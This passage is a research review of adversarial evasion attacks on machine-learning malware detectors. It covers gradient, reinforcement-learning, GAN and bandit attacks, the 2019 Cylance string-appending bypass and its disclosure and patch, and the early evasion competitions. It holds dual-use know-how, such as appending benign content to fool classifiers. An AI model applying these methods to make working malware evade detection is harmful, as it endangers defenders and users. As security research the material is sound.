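MalConv has a single layer of filters. Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, studied a network with five layers, which combine small patterns into larger ones and keep some information about where they occur. The network had learned several features that human analysts look for, such as a checksum set to zero, a missing digital signature and the names of imported functions. They contrasted this with the findings on MalConv and suggested that a deeper network might learn more robust features, but they did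 not attack the network.

In 2020 Demetrio and colleagues attacked MalConv and versions of this deeper network, using 104 malicious files. Adding bytes at the end did little against the deeper network, largely because it reads only the first 100 KB and many files are longer than that. Attacks that inserted bytes near the beginning and shifted the program's real content worked much better. The network had apparently learned to expect certain patterns in certain places, which made it vulnerable to shifted content but helped protect it against bytes added at the end.

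More training data again failed to help against attackers with full access, who fooled the versions trained on 16.3 million files more easily than those trained on EMBER. The extra data did help when attackers could only query the networks. The new attacks transferred between byte-level networks better than the single-step changes of 2018 had. None of the transferred changes affected EMBER's decision trees, which rely on many features besides the bytes the attacks altered.

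*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) notes that most of the attacks it covers targeted MalConv, a small research model from 2017. The resulting evasion rates do not measure how well the attacks would have worked against a commercial antivirus product.

Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*, replaced MalConv with a version usually called MalConv2. The original read only the first 2 MB of a file, so it missed malicious content placed later. They removed this limit by storing only the windows selected by max pooling, which cut training memory by a factor of 116. According to *Malformer* (2026), the redesign raised accuracy on EMBER's 2018 files from 91.27% to 93.29%. *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Windows PE Malware* (2024) attacks both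 versions. As a defense, *RS-Del* (2023) randomly deletes bytes to certify that limited edits to a file won't change a network's verdict.

MalConv2 can also interpret one part of a file using information from another. Raff and colleagues give the example of a program that uses encryption, which may be a sign of ransomware but is less suspicious if the program never touches the file system. The original network could not learn this, because it processed each window separately. The new one summarises the whole file and uses the summary to reduce its responses to particular windows. In principle, added bytes can therefore change the summary and weaken the network's response to the malicious code itself, which they could not do in the 2017 network.

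## Automated search against black-box detectors, 2017 to 2026

The attacks on MalConv mostly used gradients, which an attacker can compute only with a copy of the network. A commercial antivirus product normally returns only a verdict, and a detector built from decision trees, like EMBER's, has no gradient to follow even if the attacker has the whole model. From 2017, researchers tried to automate evasion without gradients.

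When a detector returns only a verdict, an attacker learns very little from each attempt, because a single change rarely flips the result. An automated attack therefore needs another way to identify which failed attempts are worth developing.

### Learning from many files

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, spread the learning over thousands of files. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions and adjusts its choices according to the rewards it receives. They set up evasion as a game that starts with one malicious file, and each turn involves:

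- **State.** The agent receives 2,350 numbers that describe the file, much like EMBER's features.
- **Action.** It picks one change from a short list, such as adding an unused section, appending bytes, renaming a section or packing the file. Details such as which bytes to append are random.
- **Reward.** The detector judges the changed file. The agent gets 10 if the verdict is harmless and 0 otherwise.

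The game ends when the file evades detection or after ten changes. The agent learns to estimate the total reward that each action will bring, so an early change can get credit for a success several turns later. Longer games make that credit harder to assign. They also encouraged the agent to add one section after another, which evaded detection but would have been an obvious sign of tampering.

Anderson and colleagues trained each agent against a decision-tree model with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The agent could make up to 50,000 changes during training and received the model's verdict after each one. They then tested each agent on up to 200 new files from the same group of malware and compared it with a program that picked its changes at random.

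| Malware | Trained agent | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed files from the VirusShare repository | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus family) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

The largest gap, three points, amounts to at most six files and could easily be chance. The agent also saw the same features as the detector, an advantage that a real attacker might lack.

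The agent did learn to reach a successful change a little sooner than the random program. Against BrowseFox files, it typically needed 1.5 changes, compared with 2.5 for the random program. For three of the four groups, packing was the change that worked most often. It isn't an additive attack, so much of this result reflects how badly the model judged packed files.

Some later agents did better. *MERLIN* (2022) reports that one learning algorithm got 67% of files past EMBER's decision trees and another got 74.2% past. Against a well-known commercial antivirus product, the same two algorithms reached 30% and 70%. The 40-point gap suggests that the choice of algorithm mattered a good deal, though this was a single product.

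### Imitating the detector

An attacker can also build a model that copies the detector's verdicts and then attack the copy, which does have gradients. Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, called their version MalGAN. It represents a program by 160 yes-or-no values, each recording whether the program uses a particular Windows function. Two neural networks train together:

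1. The generator takes a malicious program's 160 values and ten random numbers, and proposes functions to add. It can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse.
2. The real detector labels the altered programs and a batch of harmless ones.
3. The second network, the substitute detector, learns to reproduce those labels.
4. The generator changes its weights in the direction that lowers the substitute's malware score.

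The attack relies heavily on the substitute continuing to learn from the generator's output. When Hu and Tan instead trained a substitute only on ordinary programs and used its gradient to add functions one by one, the real detector still caught 91% of the altered test programs. The substitute classified them inaccurately because they were unlike anything in its training data.

Hu and Tan tested MalGAN against six types of detector, all trained on different programs from those the attacker used. It cut detection of the test programs from 92–95% to at most about 2%. When they retrained one detector on the altered programs, it caught all of them, but one more pass of training the generator brought detection back to zero. They repeated this ten times with the same result.

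Hu and Tan do not report a query count, but their figures imply about 1.3 million. They trained the generator on roughly 32,000 malicious programs, each of which needed a fresh label from the detector on every pass, and detection approached zero around the fortieth pass. Once trained, the generator can alter new programs without further queries.

The main objection to MalGAN is that it outputs a list of 160 values, not a program. Hu and Tan argued only that adding functions is safer than removing them. In the terms of Pierazzi and colleagues, Hu and Tan found a change in feature space but did not show that any edit in the problem space produces it. Adding imports to a real file also changes its size and layout, which EMBER measures but a detector with only 160 function values does not. The attack also had no limit on how many functions it could add. Anderson and colleagues point out that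 the attacker must know every feature the detector uses. Hu and Tan argue that an attacker can work out the type of feature by swapping function names between harmless and malicious files and watching the verdicts.

GAPGAN, a later system described by Ling and colleagues, trains a generator to write bytes for the end of a file, so its output is a file rather than a list of features. *Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) returned to imported functions and limited how many the attacker could add. Its detector uses 2,713 possible imports to sort programs into malware and five kinds of harmless software, such as office tools and multimedia players. For each malicious file, one model picks the harmless category the file most resembles. A generator then ranks the imports the file lacks by how far each would move it toward that category.

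In tests by Dautartas and colleagues, adding 20 imports cut detection from 87.5% to 30%, and adding 50 cut it to 5%. Among the files the detector originally caught, the evasion rates are roughly 66% and 94%. The figure for 20 imports varied widely over 20 training runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points. The attacker has much more than the detector's verdicts to work with, including its features, its training data and its full probabilities for about 2,660 files, which are used to train an imitation of the detector. They leave open whether the attack would work with queries alone.

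### Adding harmless content and then cutting it back

The genetic search that Xu and colleagues used on PDF files needed a score and a test run for every variant. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020) removed both requirements with GAMMA, an attack described in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*. GAMMA copies sections from harmless programs into the malicious file, either at the end or as new sections. The program never executes this content, so they argue that the variants don't need test runs.

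A list of numbers $s$ between 0 and 1 describes each candidate, where $s_i$ is the fraction of the $i$-th harmless section to insert. The search looks for the $s$ that minimises

$$F(s) = f(x \oplus s) + \lambda\, C(s), \qquad q \le T$$

Here $f(x \oplus s)$ is the detector's malware score for the file $x$ with the content inserted, $C(s)$ is the number of bytes added, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per added byte. The number of queries $q$ may not exceed a budget $T$.

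Suppose one candidate adds 100 KB and scores 0.60, while another adds 400 KB and scores 0.45. If $\lambda$ is 0.0001 per KB, the totals are 0.61 and 0.49, so the search picks the larger file. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, they are 0.70 and 0.85, so it picks the smaller one. A higher $\lambda$ therefore gives smaller files that are more likely to be caught. A larger query budget lets the search find better compromises between size and detection.

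The search starts with a group of random candidates and keeps the best. It makes new ones by joining the first part of one list to the last part of another and occasionally changing a number at random. Testing each candidate takes one query. If the detector returns only a verdict, GAMMA gives a detected file an infinite score and a passing file a score of 0. This still works because adding enough harmless content usually gets a file past the detector, and the search can then reduce the size while checking that the file still passes.

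In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček ran GAMMA on tens of thousands of malicious files. In one of their two collections, it increased file size by more than 1,000% on average. They had not tuned the settings for the best performance, so this does not show how small the additions could be.

### Finding the changes that mattered

Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MAB-MALWARE*, reran Anderson and colleagues' agent on 5,000 files and also found that it did no better than random changes. They blame the way the task was framed. The agent searches for good sequences of changes, which makes the search space enormous even though the order rarely matters. It chooses a type of change but fills in the content at random, so it cannot reuse content that worked. Its training also rewards every change in a successful sequence, including those that contributed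 nothing.

Song and colleagues instead treat the problem as a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. Each machine is one type of change together with its content, such as a new section holding particular bytes. The attack counts each machine's successes, $\alpha$, and failures, $\beta$, starting both counts at 1. On every turn it draws a random number for each machine from the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$ and applies the change with the highest draw. After eight successes and two failures, the draws for a machine cluster around 0.75. Draws for an untested machine can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the attack still tries it occasionally.

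When a file passes, the attack removes each change in turn and checks whether the file still passes. It then tries to replace each remaining change with a smaller one, such as a single byte in place of a whole block. Only the changes that remain count as successes, and any new content in them becomes a machine that the attack can use on later files. One or two changes were enough in most cases.

Song and colleagues' bandit attack, using only the detectors' verdicts, got 97.7% of files past MalConv and 74.4% past EMBER's decision trees. GAMMA, also restricted to verdicts, got 63.6% and 50.0% of the same files past them. Because the two attacks can make different changes to a file, Song and colleagues also compared methods of choosing from the same set of changes. The bandit did much better than random choice, while a tree search for good sequences of changes did only slightly better than random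 choice.

The changes that survived also suggest what each detector relied on. Appending harmless content accounted for most of the evasion of the two research models, while tiny edits had almost no effect on them. Tiny structural edits were often enough to evade three commercial engines. Changing a single byte got 33 of 1,000 files past one engine, 32 past another and three past the third, presumably because the engines had recognised those files by a fingerprint of their contents.

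### Whether the files still worked

Anderson and colleagues assumed that none of their changes would alter a program's behaviour, but when they ran ten of the files that had evaded detection, only eight worked. Some malware deliberately breaks the rules of the file format in ways that Windows tolerates, and their file-editing library could not handle these cases. If the same proportion held for all the evasive files, their 24% evasion rate would fall to about 19%, although ten files are too few for a reliable correction.

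Song and colleagues checked more thoroughly, applying each type of change to about 50 malicious files and comparing the behaviour of the original and altered versions on an isolated machine. With the earlier toolkit, only 93 of 253 altered files (37%) behaved as before, and nearly half of those had only had bytes added at the end. Their own rewritten changes preserved behaviour in 217 of 225 cases (96%). Anderson and colleagues found that eight out of ten files still ran, which may look better because many of their successful files relied on packing, which this comparison left out. Running is also an easier test than behaving identically. The bandit attack runs every finished file and starts again if its behaviour has changed, so its evasion rates already account for breakage.

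GAMMA and the import attack of Dautartas and colleagues rely on the argument that their changes are harmless by design, which had failed for Anderson and colleagues. The argument is stronger for GAMMA because it only inserts unused content, but adding a section altered the behaviour of 3 of 42 files in a test by Song and colleagues, who had written their code with that risk in mind. Dautartas and colleagues rebuild a file's import table so that every original call still reaches its function, but they do not report running the modified files.

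Košťál and Jureček did not check whether their modified files still worked, although they acknowledge that their tools sometimes produce faulty ones. Their headline evasion rates against the EMBER model, 98.35% and 92.20%, are therefore upper limits on the share of files that were both undetected and working. One of the tools, the open-source generator Pesidious, returned the same output for many different inputs and sometimes returned the input unchanged. Košťál and Jureček removed these cases before releasing the data.

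Those rates also combine the best result from five generators, and the target was easy to evade. The EMBER model had caught only 42% of the original files in the first collection, while EMBER2024's newer model caught 97.6% of them. The generators rarely evaded the newer model, even when Košťál and Jureček used it as the target.

### Tests on commercial engines

Researchers have often measured transfer to commercial products by uploading files to VirusTotal before and after the attack. Altered files usually get fewer detections, but the drop is hard to interpret without a comparison. Anderson and colleagues also tested random changes. For the mixed VirusShare files, their agent's changes reduced the median number of detections from 54 of 65 engines to 26, and random changes reduced it to 16.

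Demetrio and colleagues report that GAMMA evaded "more than 12" engines. According to Košťál and Jureček, it lowered the average over 200 files from about 47 detections to 35, so most of the engines still detected the files. Dautartas and colleagues added 50 imports to each of ten files, and the average fell from 48.7 detections to 22.3, though at least 12 engines still detected each file. They did not upload versions with random imports, so the rebuilt import table alone might account for part of the drop.

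Song and colleagues installed three leading products on their own machines instead of using VirusTotal, because vendors retrain on files uploaded there. Their attack got between 32% and 48% of 1,000 files past the products' static engines. Choosing at random from the same changes to the files did 8 to 9 percentage points worse on two products and equally well on the third.

Static detection is only one layer of such products. Song and colleagues altered 30 ransomware files and ran those that evaded the static engines. Two products blocked them as they ran. The third let all 30 encrypt the machine's files when it was offline, but detected every one when it could connect to the vendor's servers.

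MalwareTotal, an attack that He, Fu and colleagues published in 2024, uses reinforcement learning with a longer list of changes, including a commercial packer. Košťál and Jureček report that its designers claim evasion rates of 92.6% and 98.5% against two commercial products, compared with 17.3% and 14.9% for GAMMA. When Košťál and Jureček ran MalwareTotal themselves, the files did not consistently evade the ten leading products they selected. They had replaced the commercial packer with a free one and trained the agent against research models instead of the products. Either difference could explain the weaker result.

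### What carries over to the next file

The trained policy carries over to new malware but poorly to new detectors. Košťál and Jureček cite an agent called AMG that got 53.8% of files past EMBER, 11.4% past MalConv and an average of 2.3% past the commercial engines on VirusTotal. Random changes from the same list got 11.7% past those engines, because the agent had learned the weaknesses of one model. In tests by Song and colleagues, over 80% of files that got past one of the two research models also got past the other, but fewer than 7% got past the commercial products.

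The list of available changes transfers more easily from one product to another because it depends on what Windows tolerates in a program file. Košťál and Jureček chose to run AMG with random changes for this reason. An attacker still has to search again for every file.

A universal bypass requires the same final change to work across files, and these studies provide the least evidence on that. Dautartas and colleagues come closest to testing it, because they compared imports chosen for each file with fixed lists of the most common imports in each harmless category. With 50 imports, the fixed lists evaded detection for about 43% of previously detected files, against 94% for the per-file choices. However, they picked the lists by popularity, without testing which imports lowered the score. For spam filters, Lowd and Meek found that words chosen by testing were several times as effective as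 words guessed from public text, so a tested list of imports might do considerably better. The bandit attack reuses tested content from file to file by design, but Song and colleagues do not report how many of the 5,000 files would have evaded detection with its single most successful change.

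## The Cylance bypass of July 2019

The automated attacks above had to search again for nearly every file. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, who described themselves as "not AI experts", studied a commercial product's model themselves and found one change that worked on most files. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy said that the analysis, the bypass and the write-up took about a week.

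Cylance was a Californian company whose antivirus software depended mainly on machine learning. In November 2018, BlackBerry agreed to buy it for $1.4 billion in cash (Reisinger, *BlackBerry Will Buy Cybersecurity Firm Cylance for $1.4 Billion*, 2018). The purchase closed on 21 February 2019 (MobileSyrup, *BlackBerry completes acquisition of AI cybersecurity company Cylance*, 2019), five months before Skylight published the bypass.

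Cylance claimed its engine could detect malicious files two years before anyone wrote them, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). Cylance had paid the testing firm SE Labs for a test in which a 2015 version of its software caught malware that first appeared in 2016 and 2018. The test is good evidence that the engine could detect new malware, but the people who wrote that malware had not designed it to fool this particular model.

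Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that he and Zini wanted to test "pure AI" products, which rely almost entirely on a trained model. They ruled out Symantec and Trend Micro because their products also used other methods. They tried and failed to get CrowdStrike's software, but Cylance's was easy to download.

### How the engine reached a score

Cylance's product, including its whole model, ran on the customer's computer, which gave Ashkenazy and Zini white-box access. They described an engine that worked in several stages.

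The engine first measured the properties of a program file, such as the number and names of its sections, whether its checksum was correct, and how many of its imported functions could help it insert code into other programs. It then compared each property with known values. A match triggered instructions that raised or lowered one or more entries in a list of 7,000 numbers. For example, the engine compared the date stamp in a file's header with 3,523 date ranges, each with its own instructions, and had separate instructions for dates outside all of them.

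Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, told Vice that the engine looked at 4 million features. That figure and the figure of 7,000 could both be right if, as Skylight guessed, Cylance had started with a far longer list and kept the 7,000 features that best separated malicious files from harmless ones.

The engine then normalised the 7,000 numbers and multiplied them by three matrices in turn:

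$$h_1 = g(Ax), \qquad h_2 = g(Bh_1), \qquad s = g(Ch_2)$$

Here $x$ is the list of 7,000 numbers. Matrix $A$ reduces it to 256 numbers, $B$ transforms those into another 256, and $C$ combines them into a single score $s$. The function $g$ maps each result into a limited range, and without it the three multiplications would be equivalent to one weighted sum. Skylight took this to be a compact version of a larger neural network. The matrices hold about 1.86 million weights, based on the sizes Skylight gives.

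Cylance scored files from −1 for the most malicious to +1 for the most harmless, and the product displayed these scores as −1000 to +1000. Attackers therefore wanted high scores, unlike on EMBER's scale, where higher means more malicious.

Many of the 7,000 numbers depended on the readable text in a file. EMBER's features only summarise that text, but Cylance's engine looked up every string in a database of known strings, and each match triggered instructions that changed the numbers, much like a spam filter with a weight for every word. Skylight concentrated on strings because anyone can add text to a program, while changing the number of sections, for example, takes work specific to each file.

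### The exception list and the game

A second mechanism could overrule the score. The engine computed another list of numbers for the file, $v$, with each value between −3 and +3, and measured its distance from a few dozen stored points. Each point $c$ represented one family of programs that Cylance had marked as harmless or malicious. If

$$\lVert v - c \rVert < t$$

for a fixed limit $t$, the engine treated the file as a member of that family and gave the family's verdict, whatever the network had concluded.

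Skylight speculated that the list existed because the network had made some embarrassing mistakes, and engineers short of time had corrected them one family at a time instead of improving the network. That is plausible, since false alarms hurt vendors.

An attacker could try to disguise malware as a member of an exempt family. Ashkenazy and Zini considered this but gave up because the distance depended on thousands of features, some extremely hard to change. But the list also included names, and one of the exempt families was a popular online game.

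They reasoned that Cylance's engineers had exempted the game after a false alarm and later retrained the network until it could classify the game correctly without the exemption. A network trained that way might have learned to treat the game's strings as strong evidence that a file was harmless. If so, the strings should raise the score of any file that contained them.

The prediction was correct, but the history behind it remains a guess. Permeh did not confirm that history, but told Vice that the network learned the attributes of good files and that "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that". Ashkenazy's explanation was that Cylance had been getting false alarms on games.

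### Why the strings outweighed everything else

The first test used Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, with one byte changed. Cylance's engine scored it −852. The score rose to +999 after Ashkenazy and Zini added the game's text to the end of the file, even though every sign of malware that had produced the first score was still there.

The jump was even larger than it looks, because the squeezing function compresses scores near the ends of the scale. The range of −1 to 1 suggests that the last $g$ is the hyperbolic tangent. If so, the unrounded scores, −0.852764 and 0.9998944, correspond to sums of about −1.3 and +4.9 before squeezing. The strings therefore added about 6.2 to the sum, when 1.3 would have brought Mimikatz to the middle of the scale.

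A surplus that large helps to explain why the same strings worked on other files. Vice reports that WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, went from −1000 to 545. By the same calculation, its sum rose by at least 4.7. WannaCry ended with a much lower score than Mimikatz, perhaps mostly because it started much lower. A network with three layers does not simply add up evidence, so the strings would not have raised every file's sum by exactly the same amount.

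The game's program contained about 5 MB of strings, but the engine recognised only about 60 KB of them. Adding just those strings worked equally well.

### The disputed figures

The ten malicious programs that all got past Cylance came from a list by the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit organisation. Skylight took the 384 files for its larger test from online collections. Sources give several different success rates for that test.

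| Success rate | Who gives it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 84% | Vice | The 384 files, apparently with the strings added once |
| 88.54%, or "close to 90%" | Skylight Cyber | The same files with the strings added several times |
| About 85% | CERT Coordination Center | The rate reported to it |
| 50% | Cylance, through the CERT Coordination Center | Internal testing |

The first three are compatible. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives "over 83%", which suggests that 322 of the 384 files (83.9%) passed at first. 88.54% is 340 files, so repeating the strings got another 18 through. Repetition also raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.75. Presumably each copy of a string triggered its instructions again, a weakness that the spam filter POPFile also had in 2006.

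Files that would have passed unchanged make little difference to the evasion rate. The average score before the change was −0.92 and the minimum is −1, so at most about 8% of the files could have scored 0 or above. Even if 8% did, and all of them still passed after the change, the evasion rate among the rest would be about 82%.

Cylance's figure of 50% is hard to compare with the others, because the company did not say which files it had tested or how. It may have used malware more typical of what its customers met, or it may have added the strings only once. Skylight's collection wasn't a random sample of malware, and both companies had a stake in the result. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notices about security flaws, thought the difference hardly mattered for defenders: "Either way, attacker effort to find a successful bypass would be low." An attacker who tests files in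 private, as Klein and Peters had described, can send only the ones that go undetected.

On 21 July BlackBerry stated that the technique defeated "one of the anti-malware components of the product" in certain circumstances. It objected to the word "universal" because the product had other protections, including controls on scripts and on devices plugged into the computer. Skylight was claiming that the bypass was universal across files. The two claims are compatible, because such a bypass can still fail against a product that has other layers.

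Whether the other layers would have helped is less clear. Skylight ran some of the altered programs on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and nothing blocked them, but Skylight did not report in its post how many it ran or how it had configured the product. Permeh told Vice that the product used signatures and hand-written rules, but that the learned model took precedence. Ashkenazy attributed the failure partly to the lack of an independent check on the model.

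Ashkenazy also called the bypass a "world-first" attack of its kind on a security company's machine learning. That claim holds only if it is limited to security companies, since the reusable PDF bypass and the attack on Chrome's phishing filter both date from 2016.

### Disclosure without notice

Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without telling Cylance first. Researchers who find a flaw usually give the vendor time to prepare a fix before they publish, but Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that he and Zini "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability, rather a passive bypass". They withheld the name of the game, and Ashkenazy said they gave Cylance the technical details after publication.

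Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, agreed that Skylight had a point but called the disclosure "completely irresponsible". In its statement, BlackBerry encouraged researchers to contact the company directly.

Skylight's distinction has some merit. The fault lay in what the network had learned, so there was no faulty line of code to correct. But it exposed customers in the same way as an ordinary flaw, and organizations that record security flaws treated it as one. The CERT Coordination Center issued its notice on 1 August, and CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, passed it on in an alert titled *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability*. The case later entered AVID (2023), a database of vulnerabilities in AI systems.

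### The patch and what it repaired

BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the problem on the day Skylight published and promised an automatic repair. Three days later, on 21 July, it announced that it had fixed the version of the engine that scored files on its own servers, and that new software for customers' computers would follow within days. The repair had three parts:

- **Checks in the parser.** The parser is the component that extracts features from a file. BlackBerry added controls meant to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score.
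- **A limit on dominance.** BlackBerry said it had "strengthened the model itself to detect when certain features become proportionally overweight".
- **Fewer features.** It removed those most open to tampering.

Each part of BlackBerry's fix targeted a different part of the attack. The parser checks correspond to the preprocessing that Pierazzi and colleagues soon identified as an obstacle for attackers. The limit on dominance was meant to keep a large group of strings from outweighing the rest of the file, and it might also have reduced the benefit of repeating them. Removing features gave the attacker fewer things to add. BlackBerry published no measurements for any of these changes, so outsiders could not tell how much each contributed.

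Ashkenazy had expected a proper repair to take much longer. He told SearchSecurity that Cylance could quickly block the particular strings, but that an attacker would easily get around the block. Removing the bias would mean choosing features differently, relying much less on strings, and then retraining and checking the whole model. He also told Vice that the bias had a purpose, because a network that gave games less credit might start raising false alarms on them again. But Permeh thought retraining would be quick once he had the details. He said Cylance trained its models on about a billion files and replaced them roughly every six months. BlackBerry did not say whether it had fully retrained the network in those three days.

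The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's strings and make similar attacks harder. It still advised customers to add other defences, such as scanning downloads and email before they reach the computer, because it could not tell whether the patch covered every easy variation.

On 7 September Skylight presented its work at a security conference in Sydney and reported that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition. It could not check BlackBerry's claim to have fixed the enterprise edition because it had no access to it. The same day, Skylight named the game and published the list of strings, although by its own account home users were still unprotected. Loeb's criticism had been about July, when Skylight was still withholding both.

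In the same month BlackBerry announced that SE Labs had tested the enterprise product at BlackBerry's request. SE Labs altered common malware using Skylight's technique and some others, and the updated engine blocked every variation. This doesn't conflict with Skylight's report, which concerned a different edition. The result suggests that the enterprise repair worked, but BlackBerry's announcement doesn't give the number of files tested. A test with known techniques is also weak evidence of how the engine would fare against an attacker who studied the new model as closely as Skylight had studied the old one.

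### A peculiar list or a general weakness

Some later accounts attribute the bypass to the exception list. The CERT Coordination Center noted that Cylance had made "uncommon model design choices" to create this list. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detectors to Detect Intrusions in the Current Threat Landscape* (2020) goes further and says the strings caused the part of the product that suppresses false alarms to exempt the malware. If that were right, other vendors would have little to worry about unless they had built a similar component.

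Skylight's account doesn't support this description. Ashkenazy and Zini rejected the idea of getting malware onto the list and used the list only to work out which strings to try. The scores also suggest that the bypass worked through the neural network. A file that matched an exempt family would have received that family's verdict outright, but the altered files received a wide range of scores, and some were still flagged.

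A narrower version of the explanation is more defensible. The list may have been a symptom of unusual training that led the network to treat strings from one game as far too strong a sign that a file was safe. Skylight weakened this version in its September update by reporting that many other games worked just as well, including another it had tried. Cylance might still have had a special problem with games in general, as Ashkenazy believed. Testing strings from ordinary office or accounting software would have helped to show whether the problem was limited to games, but Skylight did not report such a test.

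In its notice, the CERT Coordination Center argued by analogy that the weakness was general. Cylance's model was a neural network, and researchers had already fooled neural networks that recognised faces or read the road for self-driving cars, so the center did not expect an easy solution. It was less sure whether the structure of program files might hinder an attacker, and said it knew of no public evidence on this. But the attacks on MalConv, all of them on Windows program files, had already provided some, so the evidence for the notice's conclusion was better than the notice suggests.

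Later work suggests that adding harmless content can also fool detectors without Cylance's list. *Dissecting Malware in the Wild* (2021), in its review of automated attack tools, reports that successful evasions came overwhelmingly from adding harmless content to the end of a file. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) describes a copy of the Petya ransomware altered with harmless sections chosen to fool a decision-tree model. The number of VirusTotal products that detected it fell from 59 to 40. This was a single file, and there was no randomly altered copy for comparison, so some of the 19 lost detections may have come from signatures that any change would have broken.

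The main contrary evidence came from *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018), which tested much cruder edits. It compared learned models with four antivirus products on malware that had undergone ten seemingly insignificant modifications. The products missed 13% to 78% of the modified files. The learned models' confidence that the files were malicious changed by less than 1% on average, and the few files that evaded them had already been close to the detection threshold.

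Those edits, however, were unrelated to what the models had learned. Random bytes also had almost no effect on MalConv, while bytes chosen with the network's help worked well. Learned detectors seem to withstand arbitrary changes but fail against selected ones, so their security depends heavily on how easily an attacker can find out which changes work. Cylance made this unusually easy because the complete model was on every customer's machine, anyone could buy the home edition, and the exception list named a family of programs that the network probably scored as safe.

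Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, combine the two explanations, blaming the exception list but also calling the attack a rediscovery of the good-word attack on spam filters. They note that access to the home edition made the attack possible. They argue that most organisations should respond to such risks by changing the system around a model, because making the model resistant takes a lot of resources and usually makes it less accurate.

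The peculiarities of Cylance's product probably explain why two people needed only a week and why 60 KB of text had such a large effect. But some strings will work against any model that counts certain features as evidence of harmlessness and lets an attacker add those features freely. How many strings work, and on how many files, has to be measured for each product. Ashkenazy suspected that the same process, though probably not the same method, would work against the antivirus products of Deep Instinct and Endgame, but he and Zini had tested neither.

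Skylight recommended using machine learning mainly for unknown files and verifying its verdicts with older techniques. The CERT Coordination Center likewise told developers to keep their signatures and rules. This would remove some of the appeal of products like Cylance's, since the vendor would again have to maintain several detection systems and update them often. Older techniques can also miss slightly altered malware. Skylight estimated that changing one byte of Mimikatz was enough to get it past about half of the endpoint products on the market, but Cylance's network caught the altered file in Skylight's first test. Older techniques could still have caught a familiar malicious program with game text at the end, provided that their signatures did not depend on the whole file being unchanged.

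### What became of Cylance

BlackBerry owned Cylance for six years. It continued to support existing users of the home edition but, according to its *Cylance Smart Antivirus Support*, stopped taking new orders for that edition through Cylance's online shop.

On 15 December 2024 BlackBerry agreed to sell the Cylance business to Arctic Wolf, an American security company. The law firm Morrison Foerster, which advised BlackBerry, gives the price as $160 million in cash, subject to adjustments, and about 5.5 million Arctic Wolf shares. After the adjustments, BlackBerry expected about $80 million at closing and another $40 million a year later. The agreed cash was about 11% of what BlackBerry had paid for Cylance. The sale came more than five years after the bypass, and competition and BlackBerry's own decisions affected the business in that time, so the price is very weak evidence of how much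 damage the bypass did.

The sale closed on 3 February 2025 (BlackBerry, 2025). Arctic Wolf launched Aurora Endpoint Security the same day, according to Security MEA's *Arctic Wolf Completes Acquisition of Cylance Assets*. BlackBerry remained a customer and shareholder of Arctic Wolf and continued to sell the Cylance products to its large government customers.

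## The malware evasion competitions, 2019 to 2022 and after

In August 2019, a month after Skylight published its bypass of Cylance, a contest opened at the DEF CON security conference in which anyone could try to get malware past machine-learning detectors. Hyrum Anderson, one of its two organisers, had worked on EMBER and on using reinforcement learning to evade detectors. In Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, the security company Endgame, which sponsored the contest and soon became part of Elastic, denied any connection with the Cylance case.

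The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition took place four times, from 2019 to 2022. Unlike many researchers who had tested automated attacks, the organisers ran each altered file in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and gave points only if it behaved as before.

### Three open models in 2019

Contestants received 50 malicious files and full copies of three models: EMBER's decision trees, MalConv, and a version of MalConv without negative weights, which should respond only to signs of malware. The organisers had set the thresholds so that each model flagged all 50 files. At these thresholds, the EMBER model flagged fewer than 0.5% of harmless files, but both neural networks flagged more than half. To evade either neural network, an altered file therefore had to look more harmless than most harmless programs. Endgame called the models "naked" and unfit for production.

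Several contestants still got past all three models at once, according to Microsoft (2020), which sponsored the next contest. Ceschin and Botacin (2021), two Brazilian doctoral students who tied for first place, describe their attempts in *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning Competition*. Random data added to the end of a file mainly affected MalConv. Text strings from harmless programs, which the Cylance bypass also used, had a large effect on all three models once the attackers added more than 10,000 of them. This is surprising for the network without negative weights, because added content should not lower its score. Ceschin and Botacin do not explain it.

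They won with an older method. They wrote a small carrier program that holds the malware as data and releases it when run, and they padded the carrier with content from a harmless program. In their example, the three models rated the result harmless with an average confidence of 93%, compared with 81% for the harmless program itself.

### Hidden models and a scoring error in 2020

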